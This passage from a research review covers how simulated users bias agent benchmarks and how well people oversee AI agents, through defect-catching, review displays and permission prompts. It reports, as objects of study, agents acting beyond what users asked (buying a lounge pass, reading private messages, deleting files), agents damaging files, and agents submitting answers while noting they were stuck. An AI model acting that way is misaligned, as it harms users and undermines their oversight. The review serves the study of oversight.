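A simulated user's personality can affect an agent's success more than whether the agent has a user at all. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three different users in each domain, with the same facts and permissions but different personalities. In bargaining, they were a cooperative negotiator, an adversarial one and one who gave way easily. Success differed by 63 points between the best and worst of the three, whereas adding the standard user had raised it by only 25.9. The differences were 33.4 points on research and 21.8 on coding, but less than seven in each service domain. The user's share of the steps barely changed, so the differences came from what the user said and when.

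The score also depends on which model plays the user. On a subset of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 15.0% alone. With a simulated user, it passed 26.7% when the user was GPT-4.1, 30.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3. The gain therefore ranged from 11.7 to 25.0 percentage points. A score on this kind of benchmark describes the agent together with a particular simulated user, whether or not that user resembles a real person.

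The same problem affects comparisons between newer agents. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents in long coding sessions in which a simulated user gradually reveals the requirements.

| Agent | Tasks solved with Opus 4.7 as the user | Tasks solved with GPT 5.5 as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% | 20.0% |

GPT 5.5 is the leading agent with one simulated user, and Opus 4.8 with the other. The percentages are consistent with 75 tasks, which would make GPT 5.5's lead only two tasks, so the reversal may be chance. But the users behaved differently. With Opus 4.8 as the agent, the GPT 5.5 user made about 90 tool calls per session, compared with 19 for the Opus 4.7 user, and exchanged nearly twice as many messages with the agent.

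### Separating information from skill

A simulated user can help an agent because it has information the agent lacks or because it is more capable. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of user with a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that each have one correct answer but may take several steps of research. The user could comment on the agent's plan, help when asked, and supply the final answer if the agent didn't give one.

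The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one condition, GPT-4o also played the user and had side information, including a human-written plan for solving the task. In the other, o4-mini, a more capable model, played the user with no extra information. Neither user had tools of its own.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
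| With a more capable user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user holding side information | 51.9% | 10% |

Information appeared to add 21.6 points and greater skill 12.3, but the two users differed by only 15 questions, which could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't fully separate information from skill, because a plan for solving a task contains know-how as well as facts.

The agent rarely asked for help. With the more capable user, it answered 20 more questions correctly than it had alone but asked for help in only about seven tasks. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from comments on the plan, from answers the user supplied, or from chance.

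In the side-information condition, the simulated user gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks. This is a particular concern because the human-written plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the user's instructions to keep it from revealing the answer and found leaks in only 6% of tasks, but that figure covers only tasks in which the agent gave the final answer. If most of the user's answers were right, they could account for much of the gain.

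Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in whenever they like. Real users do have that advantage in timing, but few of them have a written solution to the task they are delegating, as the simulated user does.

### Tests on agents from 2026

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models now outperform. Evaluators have since tested 2026 models on related questions, and one of these later evaluations also separates information from skill more clearly.

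For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database questions. A question might ask about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Each agent worked under three conditions: with the gaps and no help, with the gaps and a tool for asking a simulated human, and with all the missing information in writing from the start. The simulated human supplied information but no judgement, because it could only match a question to a list of gaps and return the stored answer, or reply that the question was irrelevant.

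The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent passed in at least one of three tries.

| Agent | Database, full information | Database, able to ask | Coding, full information | Coding, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

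These agents had the skill to do most of the tasks and could get every missing fact by asking, but they often didn't ask. Even Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the gaps in the database questions and 35% in the coding tasks. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. The two GPT models more often acted on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing.

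The design makes the drop look larger than it would in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without help, and a single unresolved gap made an agent fail the task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time.

An agent can't solve the problem by asking everything at the start, because many gaps only become apparent during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data before asking its database questions, but only 11% when it couldn't. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, an open model, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Practice on database questions also improved its questions on coding tasks.

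In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each model with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

No one answered the agents' questions. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimated what an answer would have been worth by looking at how the same model and harness did on the complete version of the task:

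estimated gain = share of runs in which the agent asks × (success rate with complete information − observed success rate in those runs)

Suppose an agent asks a question in 40% of its runs and succeeds in 10% of those, but succeeds in 80% of runs on the same tasks when given complete information. The estimated gain is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 28 percentage points. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that any question brings out all the missing information. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how a particular simulated user replies.

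When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full information. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Agents have a reason to ask when they don't know what to produce, but they can finish a task without suspecting that they have broken a rule they didn't know about. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would recover a good deal of unfinished work but leave most violations in place. Some of these violations are weak evidence of poor judgement, because the agent had no way of knowing the rule. People who delegate work can prevent them by stating their restrictions at the start.

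How often agents asked questions, and how much an answer could help them, varied more between harnesses than between models. Developers may therefore be able to improve an agent's questions without changing its model.

An agent may need to contact a user to ask for clarification, report that a goal is impossible, or seek confirmation. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) adapts tasks that agents could previously do alone, and 306 of its tasks require exactly one of these kinds of contact. Such a benchmark can show whether an agent recognises which kind a situation calls for.

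### Replaying a run from the point of intervention

A paired test can show that a user made a difference, but not which of the user's contributions mattered, because the two runs may diverge from the first step. The replay method of Canale and Soulis avoids this problem by keeping the runs identical up to the intervention, where some continue with the supervisor's action and the control runs continue with the agent's own.

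As a control, Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps without changing anything, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a supervisor who did nothing useful would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

The design also isolates the supervisor's judgement better than one that uses a simulated user with a private brief. The supervisor sees only the task and the run so far, and it can't send the agent advice because the software discards or shortens the free text in its replacement action. Any improvement therefore has to come from choosing a better action at a useful moment.

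In one example, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because its email to the customer was missing something. Thirteen models examined the failed run, and each proposed one change. Nine rewrote the email. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of an earlier refund, and the agent failed all five continuations. With its own refund, it had succeeded in three of five from that step. A count of rescues would not have shown this harm, because the original run had also failed.

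In the live test, supervisors could step in only before an irreversible action such as a refund. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, raising the success rate by 45.5 points on runs that had originally failed. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points live, compared with 45.2 when it examined the same failures afterwards. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something instead of correcting the action at hand. The agent could still make the same mistake later.

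The supervisors intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that had been going well, and did no harm on average. This doesn't show that unnecessary interventions are safe in general, because Canale and Soulis had selected good runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time after a restart, and most of the interventions were refunds or emails after which the agent could still finish the task. The 62 failures were also selected. They came from small models that repeatedly failed the same tasks, and 41 came from a single model.

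People could take the same test in place of the AI supervisors, but it would be a lot of work. Each AI supervisor made between 746 and 964 decisions over the 87 runs, and each decision required considering the whole run up to that point.

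## How far simulated users match real people

Two studies tested how closely simulated users resemble real ones by having people play the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark where a language model normally plays that role, following instructions the agent cannot see. The agent serves airline or shop customers under a written company policy, using tools that read and change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

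### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play customers talking to an agent, GPT-5.2, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models simulating the user than with people. The table shows some of the differences in behaviour. The simulator is GPT-4o in every row except the last, which shows UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users.

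| Customer's behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Turns with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Turns that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person gave details in fragments when asked and needed eight turns, while the simulated user, GPT-4o, wrote full sentences and needed three. In another, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person answered "No" and repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

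Simulators also used less accusatory language than people. But Zhou and colleagues measured these reactions by matching words across all the customer's turns, so a word such as "instead" can count as a change of approach. The figures are therefore a better measure of tone than of how often customers caught errors.

Simulators were also more generous when they rated the agent. Judging the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. People counted as successes 70.6% of the runs that the benchmark scored as failures. Some people may have had a fair objection to the scoring, but others may have missed a wrong entry in the database.

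Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and agent success into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, lower than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

The human baseline is also imperfect, because the participants were acting out a brief and the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that they had played the part well. Ordinary customers may be less orderly than these participants, and the gap between simulated and real users would then be larger than measured.

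### Task difficulty and varieties of English

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied with the choice of simulator alone, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then selected 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of them. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to its 50% average with the simulator. But there were larger differences at some difficulty levels, which partly cancelled out in the average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed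 in 60% of simulated runs.

Luck probably explains some of the difference on the hardest tasks. Five failures in five runs usually involve some bad luck, so five more runs with the same simulator might also have produced a few successes. This kind of luck doesn't readily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have had a large effect.

The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The gap is the average size of the difference between success with people and with the simulator at each level of difficulty.

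| Group | Gap from simulator (points) | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. The Standard American English speakers were white and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

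Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people to see who caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. Tests with simulated users may therefore lead developers to focus on errors in the agent's execution, when many real failures start with a misunderstanding. However, some of the human errors came from people misreading or only partly following a written brief, which is less of a problem for customers who know what they want.

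### Why uplift can come out too high or too low

Neither study measured uplift, because a τ-bench agent has nothing to do until a customer makes a request. But the differences they found could bias estimates of uplift in both directions. A cooperative simulator answers the agent's questions promptly and in full, so an agent that lacks a fact completes more tasks than it would with a real user. If the simulator also accepts faulty work that a real user would reject, the agent recovers from fewer mistakes.

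Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found strong signs of this kind of compliance. They compared 2,124 conversations between people and chatbots with 1,856 simulated ones, about plans for travel, meals, gifts and learning a skill. The simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of their conversations and criticised the chatbot in only about one. People mostly gave no feedback, but gave purely positive feedback in 25% of their conversations and some criticism in 3.3%. The chatbots differed somewhat between the two sets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

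An invented example shows how the two biases combine. Suppose an agent working alone fails 40 tasks, some because it lacks a fact and the rest because it makes an error. A simulated user supplies the missing fact 90% of the time but catches only 20% of the errors, while a real person supplies the fact 60% of the time and catches 50% of the errors.

| Causes of the 40 failures | Rescued with the simulator | Rescued with the person |
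|---|---|---|
| 30 missing facts, 10 errors | 29 | 23 |
| 20 missing facts, 20 errors | 22 | 22 |
| 10 missing facts, 30 errors | 15 | 21 |

The simulator overstates the rescue rate in the top row and understates it in the bottom row. In the middle row the totals match, although the simulator and the person rescued different tasks. A simulator that follows an accurate brief also rarely gives a wrong correction, so it may break fewer tasks than a person would and make uplift look too high. These biases could affect both *HAS-BENCH* and *Magentic-UI*, because their simulated users also worked from prepared information.

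### Making simulators more realistic

Asking a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator to be less polite, its gap from speakers of African American Vernacular English shrank by 4.9 points, but its gap from speakers of Standard American English grew by 2.4.

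Other researchers train simulators on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants did worse with such a simulator than with ordinary models playing the user, and treats this as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. A lower score can also mean that the simulator imitates users poorly. On τ-bench, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

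In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a successor, UserLM-2.0. They trained it on real chatbot conversations, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector, a second model trained to tell simulated users from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 training steps, because a simulator trained against a fixed detector learned a narrow set of tricks that fooled it.

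A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the brief, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. For tasks with seven pieces of information to convey, its rate fell to 13%, while the human rate was 82%. UserLM-2.0 was trained and tested only with chatbots, so these results don't show whether it would approve or reject an agent's actions as a person would.

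In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator partly on people's explanations of why they had sent each message. They also taught it 13 behaviours that make users harder to serve, such as changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. On τ-bench, they report an agent success rate of 63.6% when people played the customer and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models did. With simulators trained for the role, including theirs, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

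That human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues reported with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as their agent. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier result, part of the gap may come from a better agent rather than an easier simulated customer.

Matching people on one measure is also weak evidence of realism. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its simulator scored 93.2 for reactions to errors on the scale from Zhou and colleagues, compared with 93.5 for people. Because that scale counts words, a simulator could score well by sounding frustrated about as often as people do, even if it did so at the wrong moments.

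### Replaying recorded coding sessions

Recorded sessions show what real users wanted and objected to, but a new agent may act differently, so the original replies may no longer fit. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator responds only if it judges that the conditions for one of the original user's messages have arisen.

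*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gave the simulator more freedom. The software extracts what the user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request, and the simulator then writes new replies. For example, if the original user complained that an agent had committed code too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

A language model rated how closely replies from the *SWE-WhatIf* and *SWE-Together* simulators matched the real users' replies in 89 sessions, on a scale from 0 to 100. *SWE-WhatIf* scored 53.2 and *SWE-Together* scored 51.3. For three replies in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4. A person might not repeat their own replies exactly either, so 100 isn't a realistic target.

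Another test used two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The second agent should do better with a realistic simulator. With *SWE-WhatIf*, it won 66.3% of comparisons on a score that combined success with the number of user messages. With *SWE-Together*, it won 55.6%, which could be due to chance. In 96.1% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator failed at least once to step in where the real user had. The *SWE-WhatIf* simulator did this in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work the real user never requested.

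Kim and colleagues also asked 16 developers to judge replays of their own sessions. The developers marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

The simulated user's main weakness for studying oversight is that it ignores anything the recording gives no evidence about. If a new agent makes a new kind of mistake, the simulated user may not object, even if the real developer would have. It also reads every tool call and result, which a developer might only skim, so it could notice errors the developer would miss.

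### Testing the assistants that simulators train

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so a simulator can be judged by whether people prefer the resulting assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulator. Then 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of these assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

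An assistant trained with an ordinary model playing the user won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator based on real conversations won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the assistant trained using the ordinary model.

In conversations with the ordinary simulator, the score of the assistant trained with it rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people did not notice an improvement. Suh and colleagues used an assistant with only three billion parameters, and participants gave it only writing tasks, so the effect may differ for larger models and for agents that use tools.

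### Which conclusions need people

Simulated users are most useful for repeatable comparisons between versions of an agent. If developers test two versions with the same simulator on the same tasks, much of the simulator's bias affects both and partly cancels out. This works less well once they have trained or tuned an agent against that simulator, because the agent may have learned to score higher with it without becoming more useful to people.

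Rankings of agents based on simulated users are more trustworthy when the differences between agents are large and several simulators agree. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each gave people only one agent, so their studies don't show whether simulated users would rank agents the way real people do. Kim and colleagues ranked five models with simulated users and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings ordered one of the ten pairs of models differently, while the *SWE-Together* ranking differed from Agent Arena on two pairs. With so few models, this difference is weak evidence that one simulator is better than the other.

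Which agent performs best can also depend on how the user works. GPT-6 Sol ranked first in sessions where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the work, and fourth in sessions where they did. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the user simulated by GPT 5.5 tended to reveal requirements over more turns than the one simulated by Opus 4.7, so changing the simulator also changed the kind of session being tested.

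Researchers need evidence from real people to support claims about the actual success rate, the size of the uplift, users' satisfaction or differences between groups of users. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. To measure uplift, researchers also need to run the agent alone on that smaller set as a baseline, and to include enough runs in which the agent makes mistakes a person could catch.

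## Experiments with people who check an agent's work

In laboratory experiments where the errors in an agent's work are planted or already known, researchers can compare how often people miss them with how well those people think they did. Researchers have run such experiments at three points: after the agent has finished, when it asks for permission to act, and while it plans and carries out a task.

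### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Their work had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning an error that the checks didn't reveal.

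In the first round of three tasks, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 cases. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Each set of tasks came first for some participants and second for others, so easier tasks don't explain the improvement. But the feedback showed participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round rate is probably closer to how often people fix such defects without that warning.

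How often people caught a defect also depended on the defect and on their skill. One task was to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 participants fixed this defect, while nine of 12 fixed one in a billing task. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

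### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the balance should be zero, but the code gives $50.

Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not expose this error. A test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the code handles cancellations correctly and passes. To find the error, the participant has to test a refund or read the code closely. They then have to realise that $50 is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

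The researchers traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Missed at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | 71 | 6, with no further checking |
| Checked something else | 65 | 23, with only generic checks |
| Tested a specific requirement | 40 | 5, after testing the wrong one |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5, without recognising what it meant |
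| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4, without managing to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28. Of the 43 they missed, 23 had received only generic checks, and just six had received no extra checking. An employer who counted tests run or messages sent would therefore have seen plenty of activity in most of the failures.

The second round supports this reading. Participants did some extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they tested a specific requirement rose from 50% to 63%. They also recognised the defect more often when a test exposed it, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

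Participants who relied on generic checks took passing results to prove more than they can. One said that when the tests and the automatic checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another participant noticed that the task required the code to treat capital and small letters alike, but the supplied example never mixed them, and found the defect by testing input that did. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. This can work, but the person still has to know what the tests leave out, and an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests.

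Software might help by directing people to the decisions that need checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a set of 500 code changes that alter a program's documented behaviour while its existing tests still pass. They found that AI monitors generally got better at spotting important decisions, and the evidence for them, when software first organised the code and records into linked behaviours. They measured the monitors' accuracy, so it is unclear how many more defects human reviewers would catch with this help.

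### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by one correct task. The researchers suggest that the failure renewed people's attention and that a single success was enough to relax it.

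The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the lower figure, 9%, came from only six people. It is also suspiciously low. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if their extra attention had simply worn off, detection should have fallen back to about 39%. Chance probably explains part of the gap.

### Confidence and accuracy

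Participants missed a silent defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Learning their results barely changed their average confidence on these tasks, which was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's work across tasks, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. Participants also spent longer on defects they fixed than on those they missed (10.8 minutes compared with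 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar gap in a larger group. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5.

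Some of the assertions came with a written explanation, but overall the explanations didn't make people more accurate. Explanations that misdescribed the assertion led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and people who read them were more confident than people who read no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99).

### A clearer account of the agent's work

Long records of an agent's actions are hard to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better display of these records for *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

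The first study showed that people easily miss a small error in the existing display. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six but still didn't get the right answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's work too long and repetitive to review easily.

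In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking its claims to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People judged wrong answers accurately 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Judging a wrong answer took about nine minutes with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text.

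People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out wrongly. But participants also found it hard to follow a summary that left out the process, so the final design linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. It also marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted.

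Twelve new people judged four answers with the existing display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. People wrongly rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new one. They didn't catch more errors with the new display, as the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

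With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance. The evidence that people became more confident in their mistakes is somewhat stronger, but the 95% confidence interval only just excludes an effect of zero.

The marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared them by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The new display made it quicker to read what the agent reported doing, but people still had to check whether the report was true.

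### Approving actions that nobody asked for

When an agent asks for permission, the person can stop a mistake before it has any effect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had given the assistant. The other seven were overreach: actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

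In one group, people approved or refused every action. In another, a language model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and sent ten to the person. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules set by the user |
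|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time for the rules includes setting them up, and the time saved compared with requiring approval for each action could be due to chance. People in every group allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

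Yan added people to the rules group late in the study, when recruitment was no longer random. The gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among people recruited before then, so the late additions don't explain the result.

In the automated-review group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the person for review, and people approved 46% of them. A person had therefore approved every overreach action that went ahead in this group.

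The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

Every action in one category, accessing private information, was overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for it. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, the rules would have blocked 54% of all overreach without stopping any necessary action. The participants couldn't have known that in advance. In the other three categories, "never" would have blocked useful actions too.

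### Why people approve

People who face too many prompts may start approving them out of habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which each request uses up some attention and makes the next approval more automatic. Yan's results don't show this pattern, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. But 18 decisions in just over two minutes are too few to show much about how people would respond over a working day.

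The problem also seems to occur outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because the alternative is hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so a user could read it carefully and still have no good basis for refusing.

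Yan's participants did get plain descriptions, so unclear wording is less likely to explain their approvals. Those who had set rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Part of this difference arises because people who had chosen "never" in a category got no prompts there, so the more permissive people were left to answer. That can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which counts all seven actions for everyone. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

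Some of the approvals were also sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who got the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and someone can reasonably accept a helpful suggestion they hadn't thought of. Excluding that call, the rules group still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, and the group asked to approve every action approved 32%.

A better sign of a lapse is that people went against their own earlier answers. Before the task, participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or saying yes may have been easier.

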